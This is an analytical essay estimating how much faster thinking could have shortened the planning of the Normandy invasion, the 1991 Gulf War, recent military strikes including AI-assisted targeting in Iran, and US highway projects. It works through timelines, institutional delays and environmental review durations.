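Montgomery's larger landing needed another 47 tank landing ships, 144 tank landing craft and 72 infantry landing craft. Some could come from the Mediterranean, where the Allies were planning a simultaneous landing in southern France called ANVIL. The rest had to come from another month of production. On 31 January 1944 the American chiefs agreed to move the target date from 1 May to the end of May. According to Forrest Pogue's *SHAEF Revises Plans for the Attack*, the British also wanted the delay because it would make it more likely that the Soviet army would already be attacking in the east.

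Better planning might have avoided this postponement. In the spring of 1943 nobody could say with any confidence how many craft an invasion would need. The British came to Washington asking for 8,500, enough for ten divisions, and the American chiefs suspected them of naming an impossible figure to get out of the operation. Later discussions reduced the estimate to about 4,000. The planners also disagreed about how many vehicles to allow for each division in the assault, with COSSAC using 3,000 and the Washington planners 4,380. If someone had produced a convincing calculation in April 1943, the Americans might have ordered more craft then, and the yards would have had a year to build them.

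However, COSSAC's predecessors had already produced a plan, SKYSCRAPER, which Stacey judges considerably closer to the final plan than COSSAC's was. It used much the same beaches as the eventual invasion, with four divisions landing from the sea in the first wave, six more following in landing craft, and four airborne divisions. The planners warned that "to defer the decision is to decide not to be ready". On 30 March 1943, 18 days before COSSAC first met, the British chiefs declined to consider the plan.

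They objected that nobody could know how many divisions it would take to overcome "determined opposition". Harrison thinks no better estimate was possible, since the number depended on what the Germans would do over the following year. More thought would not have removed this uncertainty.

Churchill and Eisenhower recognized that COSSAC's plan was too weak as soon as they saw it, long before Montgomery did. Churchill asked at Quebec for at least a quarter more troops in the landing, and Eisenhower said in October that the plan lacked "wallop". But Morgan had no authority to demand more ships, so the Allies did not settle on a larger force until January. Most of the month's delay was therefore institutional time.

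### Disagreement between the Allies

The clearest example of institutional time came before COSSAC's first meeting. At the Casablanca conference, the Combined Chiefs decided on 22 January 1943 to set up the staff (Naval History and Heritage Command, *The Strategic Background of Overlord*). In March the British handed Morgan a pile of papers several inches thick and gave him 24 hours to propose how to organise the expedition. He met the deadline, according to the *History of COSSAC* (1944), compiled by Eisenhower's headquarters, SHAEF. But the British and Americans kept amending his instructions and issued the final version only on 23 April, 91 days after the Casablanca decision. COSSAC took slightly less time than that to go from its first meeting to an outline plan.

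A longer gap followed the outline plan. For 172 days, from 15 July 1943 to Montgomery's briefing on 3 January 1944, COSSAC could add little of substance to the tactical plan. That was 41% of the time between the first meeting and the landing. Roosevelt was slow to name a commander, partly because the Americans wanted one man to command both north-west Europe and the Mediterranean, which Churchill refused to accept. When the new commanders started work, they had to resume planning where COSSAC had left off in July.

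The argument over ANVIL, the planned landing in southern France, began on 5 January, when Eisenhower's chief of staff passed on Montgomery's demand to cancel it and use its landing craft in Normandy. The American chiefs wanted to keep ANVIL, partly because the Allies had promised it to Stalin. The British increasingly wanted the resources for Italy. Eisenhower's staff looked for a compromise by loading ships more fully, which Montgomery's planners thought dangerous. On 21 March, Eisenhower finally recommended that ANVIL not take place at the same time as Overlord. For those 76 days, the planners did not know how many landing craft they would have.

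The last two periods make up 248 of the 416 days, but they did not delay the invasion by nearly that long, because troops were arriving and shipyards were working throughout. The autumn gap probably contributed to the one-month postponement. The ANVIL dispute made planning harder in early 1944, but the date had already moved to the end of May.

An earlier disagreement may have caused a much longer delay. In April 1942 the Allies agreed on a major invasion of France in 1943, code-named ROUNDUP. By the end of July they had decided to invade North Africa instead, after the British rejected an emergency landing in France that year. According to Stacey, this decision delayed the cross-Channel attack until 1944. It is much less certain that an invasion in 1943 would have succeeded, because German submarines sank 141 ships in March 1943 and the Allies did not yet control the air over France.

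Faster thinking would not necessarily have ended these arguments sooner, because the British wanted information from battles that had not yet happened. They had a small army that they could not replace if they lost it, so they wanted to see how each campaign went before committing themselves to the next. The Americans expected to have a very large army and wanted a fixed date to prepare for. Each side understood the other's reasons quite well.

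### Dieppe and other tests

The planners could learn some things only by attempting a landing. On 19 August 1942 about 6,100 men, most of them Canadian, set out to raid the French port of Dieppe. The British intended the raid partly as a test of whether the new LCTs could land tanks on a defended beach and whether troops could capture a port by direct attack. The attack failed within hours. Only 2,500 men came back, including about 1,000 who had never landed.

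The army's main conclusion was that troops needed overwhelming fire support while landing, including from vessels close to the shore. No suitable vessels existed, so the British converted LCTs to carry guns or hundreds of rockets. They first used these craft in Sicily in July 1943, almost eleven months after the raid. They also developed an armoured vehicle for engineers working under fire and kept the Dieppe naval force together to experiment and train.

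Someone had partly foreseen the problem and proposed using heavy bombers at Dieppe, but the planners took them out of the plan. A faster thinker might have argued more strongly for keeping them, but before the raid the argument would still have been about something nobody had tried. In providing a trial, Dieppe resembled the pilot plants that the Manhattan Project mostly skipped.

The raid's effect on the overall plan is less clear. Within three months British and American planners had dropped the idea of many scattered landings in favour of a single concentrated one. Harrison says only that this happened "whether as a direct result of Dieppe or not".

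The planners learned more from later operations. In Sicily the Allies supplied a large army over open beaches, which suggested that an invasion might not need to capture a port at once. But the Mediterranean has almost no tide, so the planners could not assume that this would work in the Channel. At Salerno, in Italy, troops landed without a preliminary bombardment and had to fight hard to stay ashore. The American naval commander then reported that such a bombardment was essential. In October 1943, on the English coast, the 3rd Canadian Division rehearsed the whole assault. Fog kept the bombers on the ground, but the exercise showed that army guns could hit an area of beach while still at sea.

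Training took time as well. The Americans set up an Assault Training Center in April 1943 but did not open its first courses until September. They had few troops to train, few craft to train them in, and legal difficulties in taking over hundreds of private properties. When Churchill pressed for more airborne troops in February 1944, the air commander replied that he could not increase the force by "one more pilot", because crews took so long to train.

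Since the Allies did not expect to capture a working port quickly, they decided to bring their own. At a conference in June 1943, Commodore John Hughes-Hallett, who had commanded the naval force at Dieppe, proposed prefabricating harbours and towing them across the Channel. The breakwaters would be sunken ships and hollow concrete blocks about six storeys high. When COSSAC submitted its plan, engineers were still experimenting with the designs and nobody had ordered the blocks. The idea had been around since 1942, so the work could have started earlier. But finishing the harbours sooner would not have brought the landing forward unless the landing craft were also ready sooner, just as the factory in the first example had to wait for its transformer no matter how early the building was finished.

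The Allies also had to weaken the German air force, which COSSAC considered the most important condition for success. They bombed aircraft factories, but German fighter production rose anyway. Losses in combat did more damage, since pilots were harder to replace than aircraft. In the first five months of 1944 the Germans lost 5,009 fighters in the west. From March the Allies bombed the railways that would carry German reinforcements to Normandy. Until about a month before the landing, they doubted that aircraft could reliably destroy bridges. Then American fighter-bombers hit one over the Seine, and that test led to attacks on others.

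### Tides, weather and the final date

The Allies chose the target date of 1 May 1944 before the plan was written. At the Washington conference, the American chiefs first suggested 1 April, the earliest date on which they expected suitable weather and the planned end of a bombing campaign against Germany. The British asked for another month so that the spring thaw in Russia would be over and the Soviet army could attack at the same time.

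The weather varied little from month to month within the campaigning season. For the landing, the Allies wanted at least four days of light winds. A 1943 staff paper in the published records of the U.S. State Department counts such spells over ten years: 18 in April, 21 in May, 19 in June, 16 in July and 23 in August. The paper concludes that, as far as the assault itself was concerned, the Allies could postpone it until September.

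Choosing the day was harder. The navy needed daylight to control the fleet and aim its guns, and the troops had to land about three hours before high water. That left two short periods in each lunar month. COSSAC's planners thought they could predict a three-day calm spell only 24 hours ahead, and even then with odds of ten to three.

The shortage of landing craft had moved the target date to 31 May. Eisenhower then chose 5 June, the first day after that with suitable tides and moonlight. On 4 June he postponed the landing by one day because his forecasters expected a storm. Better calculations might have given him a more reliable forecast, but the storm would still have prevented a landing on 5 June. If he had missed 6 and 7 June as well, he would have had to wait about two weeks for the next suitable tides, and a severe gale hit the Channel on 19 June.

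The landing took place 36 days after the original target date. About 30 days of the delay were due to landing craft and coordination with the Soviet Union, five to the tides and moon, and one to the weather.

### Could instant planning have brought the landing forward?

If COSSAC had finished its outline plan on the day it first met, the Combined Chiefs could have approved it in Washington in May instead of at Quebec in August, but the plan would then have waited three months longer to be carried out. Britain would still have had one American division, and the shipyards would still have been busy with escort ships. At Casablanca the Allies had hoped to have fifteen American divisions in Britain by the end of 1943, but SHAEF describes the figures as greatly exaggerated. Nobody at the Washington conference proposed a full-scale invasion before April 1944.

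In these circumstances planners have little reason to hurry, and some of the Allied planners' work may simply have expanded to fill the time available, a tendency often called Parkinson's law. Morgan told his staff to approach the problem as though nobody had planned anything before. He had his British planners look again at landing near Calais, which earlier planners had rejected, and after two weeks they rejected it too. Another committee studied fire support from August to December 1943 and concluded that the existing methods were generally satisfactory. These checks were probably worth making, but the Allies might well have managed without them if they had been able to invade in the autumn of 1943.

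There were also good reasons to finish the plan late. Air photographs first showed obstacles below the high-water mark on the French beaches on 20 February 1944, and the Germans kept adding more. In one place they laid a double row 2,300 yards long in four days. The engineers could not plan how to clear the obstacles until they had located them. In late May the Allies discovered German reinforcements in the area where an American airborne division was due to land, and had to move its landing zones. A detailed plan from 1943 would have needed rewriting.

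The last few months were much busier, and Harrison writes that commanders at times despaired of being ready. Planning may have come close to delaying the invasion then. But both army plans were complete by 20 March, 78 days before the landing, and lower-level staffs were already working on their own plans. The available evidence does not show that the fleet ever waited for a plan.

A low estimate of the time that faster thinking could have saved is therefore zero. The highest plausible estimate is about a month, which assumes that a better calculation in the spring of 1943 would have persuaded the Americans to build enough landing craft for an invasion on 1 May 1944. That is 7% of the 416 days, which limits the overall speedup to a factor of 1.08. Even this saving is doubtful, given how the British chiefs responded to SKYSCRAPER. Counting it also stretches the definition of the accelerable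 share, since it would come from the Allies making a different decision.

### Other start and end dates

The 21% figure counts from COSSAC's first meeting, but the British had outlined ROUNDUP in December 1941. By May 1942 British and American officers had set up staffs to plan it, as Ruppenthal describes in *The Inception of OVERLORD and Its Logistic Aspects*. The campaign was also far from over on 6 June, since Overlord's stated aim was to secure a base in France for further operations.

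| Start | End | Planning ends | Planning share | Speed-up ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUNDUP outlined, mid-December 1941 | Landing | Outline plan | 64% | 2.8 |
| ROUNDUP staffs at work, May 1942 | Landing | Outline plan | 57% | 2.3 |
| Casablanca decision, 22 January 1943 | Landing | Outline plan | 35% | 1.53 |
| COSSAC's first meeting, 17 April 1943 | Landing | Outline plan | 21% | 1.27 |
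| COSSAC's first meeting | Landing | British army plan, 20 March 1944 | 81% | 5.3 |
| COSSAC's first meeting | Liberation of Paris, 25 August 1944 | Outline plan | 18% | 1.22 |
| COSSAC's first meeting | German surrender, 8 May 1945 | Outline plan | 12% | 1.13 |

The high shares in the first two rows are misleading because the early planning overlapped with much other work. According to the naval commander's official despatch, published in The Gazette, a skeleton staff had been planning supplies and facilities for a cross-Channel invasion since May 1942. As a result, preparations were far advanced before the operational plan took shape. The Allies were also fighting in North Africa during those months, using many of the troops and ships that ROUNDUP would have needed.

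The rows that end after the landing have the opposite problem, because they include the months of fighting that followed but not the planning commanders did during those months. COSSAC had expected the armies to advance in carefully prepared steps, with long pauses between them. It did not foresee the battle of attrition in Normandy or the rapid pursuit across France that followed, so commanders had to plan much of the campaign as they fought it.

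## The Gulf War of 1990–91 and recent military strikes

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. A coalition led by the United States began bombing Iraq on 17 January 1991, launched a ground attack on 24 February and ceased fire on 28 February, about 100 hours later. The crisis lasted 210 days from invasion to ceasefire.

In 1990 the United States already owned almost everything it would use in the Gulf War, but most of it was in the United States or Germany. The Allies in 1943, by contrast, had to wait for shipyards to build their landing craft. The Gulf War is therefore a good case for studying how long it takes to move an existing army and whether planning caused any delay.

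| Date | Planning | Forces |
|---|---|---|
| 7–8 August 1990 | Air Force staff start an air plan | First American troops leave for Saudi Arabia |
| 17 August | Air plan delivered | More than 100 combat aircraft in the region |
| 18 September | Four officers start a ground plan | First corps still arriving |
| 22 October | Plan for two corps presented | Three divisions of the first corps in place |
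| 8 November | Work on the details continues | Second corps ordered from Germany |
| 5 December | Work on the details continues | Second corps' first ship arrives |
| 16 December | Plan for the whole offensive issued | Second corps arriving |
| 17 January 1991 | Ground plan still under revision | Air campaign begins |
| 18 February | Last revisions | Second corps' last equipment leaves the ports |
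| 24 February | | Ground war begins |

### Ten days for the air plan

On 8 August General Norman Schwarzkopf, head of Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, asked the Air Force for ways to retaliate if Iraq did something worse, such as using chemical weapons. Colonel John Warden's staff at the Pentagon had started planning an air campaign the day before, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), though Air & Space Forces Magazine's chronology, *The Gulf War*, dates the start to 8 August. Warden briefed Schwarzkopf on the concept on 10 August and brought him a plan of about 200 pages on 17 August. It listed 84 targets, and Warden expected to hit them all in six to nine days.

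*On Target* (Davis, 2002), an Air Force history, also gives ten days for this work. But Warden had published a book on air campaigns in 1988, and Central Command had rehearsed a war with Iraq in an exercise that ended days before the invasion. Its air planners had a list of Iraqi targets dated 15 June. Warden and Central Command had therefore done part of the work before the ten days began, as had the start-up that promised results in 24 hours.

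Warden thought that commanders might have to use the plan within two weeks. They used it 153 days later, after it had changed a great deal. The original plan largely ignored the Iraqi army in Kuwait, but Colin Powell, the most senior American officer, wanted that army's tanks destroyed. Charles Horner, who commanded the air forces in the region, worried that bombing Iraq might provoke the army into invading Saudi Arabia. He had little enthusiasm for an air offensive until a large ground force was in place to block an invasion, so even the air attack had to wait for troops.

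Planners had 218 targets by 11 October and 476 by 15 January. They could add targets partly because more aircraft had arrived and partly because they knew more about Iraq. But gaps remained, and American intelligence began to pay attention to Al Atheer, an important nuclear site, only near the end of the war. Faster analysts might have got more out of the information they had, but much of what they needed was missing.

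### The ground plan

Within days of the invasion, Schwarzkopf estimated that he would need eight to twelve months to assemble enough forces for an attack. His staff had little time to plan it at first because they were busy moving troops to Saudi Arabia to defend the country. According to *Whirlwind War*, the US Army's official history, serious planning began on 18 September, when Schwarzkopf explained his rough idea to four specially chosen officers.

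The planners presented a first plan on 6 October. It used only the single corps (a group of several divisions) already on its way, and it looked like a bloody frontal assault. On 10 and 11 October President George Bush and his advisers heard the plan and told Central Command to develop it further and to ask for more troops if necessary. By 22 October the planners had a version in which two corps would swing west around the Iraqi defences. Powell agreed to support the request for a second corps.

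This took 34 days, and the planners spent some of them studying the terrain. Maps of the desert were scarce, so they flew over parts of it, drove through it and walked it, while the troops already there tested whether heavy vehicles could manoeuvre on the sand.

More detailed planning continued during the build-up, as it had before Normandy. Central Command issued its plan for the whole offensive on 16 December, and the two corps settled some of their differences in a map exercise at the end of the month. Serious work on a full ground plan began only in January, according to *The Offensive Takes Shape*, a later chapter of the Army history, and staffs were still changing details on the eve of the attack.

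### Moving two corps

The first corps, XVIII Airborne Corps, began to move on 8 August, according to a short U.S. Army account of the war. Light troops could fly, but most of the equipment had to travel to a port, wait for loading and spend two weeks at sea. One tank battalion first had to replace the gun barrels on 21 of its 58 tanks. By mid-October, three of the corps' divisions had arrived in full.

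The second, VII Corps, was stationed in Germany. On 30 October Powell and Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, told Bush that reinforcements could not all be in place before 15 January. Bush approved the move the next day but kept it quiet until after the congressional elections on 6 November. Cheney signed the orders on 8 November. The eight days between approval and orders were institutional time, although the Army in Europe, which had been preparing for a possible move since September, kept preparing during them.

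It then took 102 days for the last of the corps' equipment to leave the Saudi ports for the desert. The Army moved more than 122,000 people and 50,500 pieces of equipment out of Germany in about seven weeks, using 407 trains, 421 barge loads and 154 shiploads. Bad weather and dock strikes slowed the loading, and by the target date of 15 January, 91% of the corps' soldiers had arrived but only about two thirds of its vehicles. The corps still had to take more than 6,000 armoured vehicles over 340 miles from the Saudi ports into the desert.

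Better planning could have shortened execution. Many units found their equipment scattered across several ships, and nobody had properly coordinated the ships with the flights. On 9 January more than 35,000 soldiers were waiting at the ports for their equipment or for transport. A faster planner might have drawn up better loading lists in the few days between the order and the first trains. *Whirlwind War* does not estimate how much delay the confusion caused.

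### What set the date of attack

The date of the ground attack depended mainly on how long it took to move troops, equipment and supplies. VII Corps' last equipment left the ports only six days before the attack. The Army also had to wait until the bombing had started before moving its troops and 60 days of supplies into position, to keep the western flanking attack secret. Its staff expected this move to take two weeks. Central Command had hoped to begin the ground attack about three weeks into the air campaign, around 7 February, but VII Corps would probably not have been ready by then.

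The bombing began on 17 January 1991, two days after the United Nations deadline for Iraq to leave Kuwait. The deadline was also the earliest date by which Cheney and Powell had expected to complete the build-up. Both would have been reasons not to start much sooner, even though the air planners had known since mid-September that they would have enough aircraft to start earlier. Faster air planning would not have changed the deadline or sped up the build-up.

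The low estimate of the time faster thinking could have saved is therefore zero, as it was for Normandy. A high estimate is 34 days, which assumes that Bush would have ordered VII Corps to move 34 days earlier if the two-corps plan had been ready on 18 September. This is 16% of the 210 days and gives a speed-up ceiling of 1.19.

Even 34 days is probably an overestimate of what faster thinking could have saved. XVIII Airborne Corps was still gaining units in early November, so sending a second corps earlier might have meant competing for ships and ports. Bush was also waiting to see whether economic sanctions would work. Schwarzkopf later said he had prepared the one-corps plan only because Washington asked for it, and mainly to show how hard such an attack would be. If so, he already knew he wanted another corps, and some of the 34 days went to persuading other people.

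On the other hand, a faster staff could have planned both the defence and the attack in August, instead of leaving the attack until September. That might have saved more time in principle, but the first priority was still to get enough troops to Saudi Arabia to protect it.

### Ukraine's strike on Russian airfields, June 2025

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked four Russian military airfields with 117 drones. The attack took a few hours. Axios' *How Ukraine's "Spiderweb" ensnared Russia* (2025) quotes President Volodymyr Zelensky as saying that one year, six months and nine days had passed "from the start of planning to effective execution". By that count, planning began around 22 November 2023, 557 days before the attack.

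News reports and official statements describe the period before the attack differently. AP reports more than 18 months of planning. UNITED24 Media's *Zelenskyy Confirms 34% of Russian Cruise Missile Carriers Hit* calls it "planning and preparation". In its statement *June 1, 2025*, the Security Service of Ukraine, which carried out the attack, says only that it prepared the operation for over a year and a half.

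None of these accounts breaks down the time into planning, procurement, movement and waiting. Axios comes closest, reporting that Ukrainian operatives spent months preparing inside Russia. Approval seems to have come early, since the Indian news site ThePrint reported Zelensky as saying he had authorised the operation 18 months earlier. There is no public information on whether the attackers were ready sooner and waited for a good moment.

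The 557 days cannot all have been planning. If they were, the planning share would be more than 99.9%, the speed-up ceiling would be above 1,000, and Ukraine could have attacked on the day somebody thought of it. If the preparations inside Russia took six months and faster thinking could have removed all the rest, the ceiling would be about three. That estimate allows no time for procurement before those six months, so the true figure could be much lower.

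### AI-assisted targeting in Iran, 2026

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. They had help from the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled platform from the American company Palantir.

Maven analyses data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, writes that it supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes. It therefore speeds up the step from raw information to a target list. In August 1990 Warden's colleagues spent about a week on this step for 84 targets. They marked aim points with pinpricks on archive photographs and sent these to a mapping agency in St Louis, which converted the pinpricks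 into coordinates.

Hitting 1,000 targets in a day requires a comparable number of bombs and missiles already within range, however quickly planners choose the targets. The aircraft or ships that carry the weapons must be there too, with crews, fuel and usable bases. Moving all of this into place can take weeks, as can replacing weapons after the first strikes, and the 24 hours include neither.

The Gulf War planners, who had nothing like Maven, also expected to fly more than 1,000 attack sorties a day once their forces had arrived. A sortie is one flight by one aircraft, and several may go to the same target, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Still, a military with months to prepare can choose many of its first targets by slower methods. Faster targeting presumably helps more after the first few days, when commanders need new targets quickly. The 1991 planners had worked out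 the first 48 hours in great detail but the later phases in much less.

The fast start did not end the war quickly. Almost nine months later, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

On the first day, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. More than 150 people died, 123 of them children, according to Jagran's Hindi-language report *ईरान-अमेरिका युद्ध* (2026). Jagran blames old information and excessive reliance on AI. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) explains that the site had changed but the military had not adequately updated its record. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).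 The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

If outdated information was the cause, analysing the same record faster would not have corrected the error. Somebody would have had to look at the site again or find a newer picture. Software could flag old records, but checking them may still take time, and commanders who want to strike quickly have a reason to skip the check.

### Preparation and action

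In war, "execution" often means only the military action itself. Zelensky's phrase has no stage between planning and execution, so all of Ukraine's preparations fall under planning. A builder would count delivering the steel as part of execution. By that standard, shipping a tank to Saudi Arabia is also execution, even before the tank is used.

For the Gulf War, the result depends heavily on what counts as execution. The figures below all cover the 210 days from the invasion to the ceasefire and treat all the time before execution as planning.

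| What counts as execution | Execution time | Planning share | Speed-up ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ground war alone | About 4 days | 98% | 50 |
| All the fighting, from 17 January | 42 days | 80% | 5 |
| Movement and fighting, from 8 August | 204 days | 3% | 1.03 |

The 80% figure overstates what faster thinking could have saved, because it is mostly time spent moving two corps by ship, train and convoy. The 3% figure understates it, because American troops set off six days after the invasion, before anyone had a plan for a ground attack, so all the planning for that attack counts as execution. The high estimate of 16% counts only the weeks in which a finished plan might have got VII Corps moving earlier.

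## Major highways in the United States

Before a state can build a major highway in peacetime, it has to consult the public, comply with dozens of environmental laws and negotiate with landowners. These steps usually take longer than construction. By contrast, when the US government took land for the Manhattan Project, it gave some residents 30 days to leave.

The most widely quoted estimate of the time involved comes from the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), which gives states federal money for roads. Siggerud (2002) presented it to the Senate for the GAO in *Highway Infrastructure*. The American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO) has made its own estimate. The Congressional Research Service's 2011 report *Accelerating Highway and Transit Project Delivery* compares the two.

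| Phase | FHWA estimate (years) | AASHTO estimate (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 4–5 | 2–3 |
| Preliminary design and environmental review | 1–5 | 4–6 |
| Final design | 2–3, including land | 2–3 |
| Buying land and moving utilities | Included above | 1–2 |
| Construction | 2–6 | 2–3 |
| Total | 9–19 | 11–17 |
| Share before construction, short end to long end | 78% to 68% | 82% at both ends |
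| Speed-up ceiling if all of that were thinking | 4.5 to 3.2 | 5.5 to 5.7 |

The shares assume that a project is either quick or slow in every phase. On the FHWA's figures, a road with quick preparation (seven years) and slow construction (six years) would spend 54% of its time before construction, while one with slow preparation (13 years) and quick construction (two years) would spend 87%.

The FHWA based its estimate on the judgement of its staff and several state highway departments, because nobody kept central records of how long projects took. State officials told the GAO that the resources needed to keep such records would be better used to finish roads. The estimate covers only major new roads with significant environmental effects, about 3% of federally funded highway projects. Most of the rest are repairs and improvements, which generally go from planning to construction within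 a year.

The FHWA also seems to have underestimated the second phase. When it studied 37 such projects in 2001, the environmental review alone had taken an average of five years and seven months, longer than its maximum estimate for review and preliminary design together.

### Six highways in three states

Siggerud also examined six new roads that California, Florida and Texas finished between mid-1999 and mid-2002. The states had no data on the planning phase, so the figures for these roads start with preliminary design.

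| Road | Preliminary design and review | Final design and land | Construction | Total | Share before construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State Route 168, California | 3 y 8 m | 3 y 4 m | 2 y 3 m | 9 y 4 m | 76% |
| Fort Green/Ona Road, Florida | 2 y 7 m | 4 y 5 m | 1 y 6 m | 8 y 3 m | 82% |
| State Highway 146, Texas | 4 y 4 m | 4 y 5 m | 2 y 10 m | 9 y 8 m | 71% |
| State Route 198, California | 4 y | 6 y 8 m | 3 y 6 m | 14 y 3 m | 75% |
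| State Road 115, Florida | 1 y 7 m | 1 y 2 m | 2 y 6 m | 6 y 7 m | 62% |
| U.S. Highway 290, Texas | 9 y 8 m | 10 y | 3 y 1 m | 15 y 3 m | 80% |

Phases overlapped, especially in Texas. The three phases of U.S. 290 add up to almost 23 years, but the road took just over 15.

Faster thinking would have helped with some of the problems officials remembered. Engineers had to redesign Highway 146 to leave room for tall trucks, and they had to redesign the Fort Green road to fix its drainage. On U.S. 290, an unstable slope forced an extensive redesign after construction had begun, so some of the thinking time on that road counts as execution time.

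Other delays had little to do with analysis. California shelved Route 198 after earthquakes so that it could strengthen existing structures around the state. A landowner on Highway 146 died during negotiations, and the land had to go through probate. Owners along U.S. 290 refused the state's offers, so the state had to take their land by compulsory purchase. On State Road 115, which the state split off from another project, 15 months passed between the end of one phase and the start of the next.

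U.S. 290 was the slowest of the six even though it did not need an environmental impact statement, the most demanding kind of review. Only the two California roads did. The designers of U.S. 290 still had to change the access roads to protect a historic property and deal with wetlands that nobody had noticed before.

### Funding, land and public agreement

The Congressional Research Service concludes that environmental review is usually not the largest source of delay. It also attributes delay to the time needed to agree locally on what to build, find the money, and deal with residents, businesses, utilities and railways. In a later report, *The Role of the Environmental Review Process in Federally Funded Highway Projects* (2012), it again finds that other causes of delay are more common, but describes the evidence as limited.

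Much of that evidence comes from asking officials. In a survey from 2002–03, FHWA field staff gave the main reason for each delayed impact statement. They named lack of funding for 18% of the projects, local controversy for 16% and low priority for 15%. Issues with the natural or human environment, such as wetlands and historic sites, accounted for 25%. Staff described another 13% only as "complex", which might include environmental problems or difficult engineering.

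These percentages count projects, not months, so they do not show what share of a project's time could be accelerated. They also measure delay, not duration. A review that takes five years, as everyone expected, causes no delay but still lengthens the project by as much as five years. Environmental review could therefore be one of the longest phases even if the Congressional Research Service's conclusion is correct.

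The apparent cause of a delay can also be misleading. If engineers change the limits of a road, the environmental staff may have to repeat their studies, and the delay then appears to be environmental. The FHWA has pointed out that to find the real cause, one would need to know the project's critical path. In a study of highway reviews in Oregon, 83% of projects had delays from design changes and 75% had delays from the concerns of citizens or property owners. Some of those concerns led to the design changes.

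Land purchase typically has to wait for the federal decision that ends the environmental review, and construction has to wait for the land. Moving pipes and cables can add time. States expect utility companies to do this for little or no compensation, so the companies have no reason to hurry. A faster engineer could identify the pipes earlier, as some states now do during design, but old records are often poor, so somebody may have to survey the site.

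A lack of money can delay a highway even after its environmental review is complete. One state told the GAO that it had finished several impact statements for highways it could not afford to build (*Highway Projects*, 2012). If a shelved project later regains support, officials may have to update the old studies.

Lawsuits can also delay a highway. Opponents of a highway in Alaska sued in 2006, and the courts found its environmental impact statement invalid and stopped the work. The state began a new statement in September 2011 and expected a decision in late 2013. A more careful first statement might have survived the challenge and saved several years. But opponents can sue over a good statement too, and the court would still need time to hear the case.

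Much of this waiting disappears in an emergency. After the I-35W bridge in Minneapolis collapsed, contractors finished its replacement in just over a year. According to the FHWA, emergency projects rarely lack funding, priority or public support. Engineers may also have less to decide, since they can often rebuild roughly what was there before.

### The length of environmental reviews

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving or funding them. If the effects are likely to be significant, the agency must produce an impact statement. To do so, it announces the study, publishes a draft for comment, issues a final version and then records its decision. Agencies also use the NEPA process to organize their compliance with other laws, such as those on endangered species and clean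 water. Those laws would still apply to roads if Congress repealed NEPA.

The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) gives a median time from announcement to final version of 2.2 years for impact statements finished in 2024, down from 3.6 years in 2019. These figures cover all federal agencies and include regulations and land-management plans as well as construction, and the figures for highways are higher.

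| Reviews | Measure | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 37 highway projects, studied in 2001 | Average | 5 years 7 months |
| 32 highway projects, fiscal year 2009 | Average, to decision | 6 years 11 months |
| 5 California highway projects, before the state took over reviews | Median, to final statement | 16 years 2 months |
| 23 California highway projects, after it took over | Median, to final statement | 5 years 10 months |
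| All federal agencies, 2024 | Median, to final statement | 2.2 years |
| Low-carbon energy projects, roughly 2010–2025 | Median, to decision | 2.75 years |

The California figures come from Caltrans (2026), the state's transport department, which took over the federal government's role in these reviews in July 2007. The real saving is probably smaller than the apparent one of more than ten years. The "before" figure rests on five projects, and the "after" figure includes only reviews that started after the change and ended by March 2026. A review that took 16 years would have had to start by early 2010 to be counted. Still, the median time for environmental assessments, a shorter type of review, also fell, from 54 to 40 months, and those samples are much larger.

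The energy figure is from *NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka and Landau, 2026), which analysed a new collection of review documents but did not test whether the reviews delayed the projects.

In 2023 Congress gave agencies two years to finish an environmental impact statement and one year to finish an environmental assessment, with extensions in some cases. About 41% of the impact statements finished in 2024 had taken two years or less. Agencies would have to finish most highway statements much faster to meet the two-year limit. The Department of Transportation's *Surface Transportation NEPA Process Improvements Report to Congress* (2024) shows a downward trend in completion times since 2005.

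Some of that improvement may come from measuring from a later starting point. The two years begin when an agency announces the study, and the Department of Transportation encourages states to collect data, consult the public and identify alternatives before then. This early work may well save time overall by avoiding duplication, but the official duration would fall even if it saved none. Zapatka and Landau find a similar effect in energy projects. Statements that built on an earlier, broader study took a median of 593 days, compared with 1,087 for ordinary ones, but the 593 days exclude time spent on the earlier study.

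### Hours of work and months of waiting

An environmental impact statement usually takes two to four years and costs between $100,000 and $1 million, according to a researcher at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory (2024). If the work costs $100 an hour, $100,000 pays for 1,000 hours, or about six months of one person's time, and $1 million pays for about five years. A team of five could therefore finish even a $1 million statement in about one year, rather than two to four, if they could all work on it at the same time.

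Part of the remaining time is spent waiting. The Council on Environmental Quality warns that the durations it reports include periods when nobody was working on the review. Agencies rarely recorded these pauses, but they sometimes mentioned them when explaining why they missed the new deadlines. The council's *Report to Congress on Missed Deadlines* collects cases from June 2023 to June 2025, mostly shorter assessments.

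One housing project took almost 13 months to review, but no more than seven of those were active work, because the applicant spent six months preparing its final application. At Fort Meade, an Army base in Maryland, three organisations had signed off on a new building by December 2024, but the base's lawyers held up the garrison commander's signature from January until May. The Council on Environmental Quality published a list of these and other explanations.

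The Army Corps of Engineers, which issues permits for work affecting waterways, had almost finished its assessment of new lanes on two highways near Washington when a lawsuit put it on hold. For an extension of the New Jersey Turnpike, the Corps sent its permit conditions to the road's operator on 19 March 2025 and received no reply until 8 May. An AI could have read the conditions in seconds, although the operator might still have needed time to decide whether to accept them.

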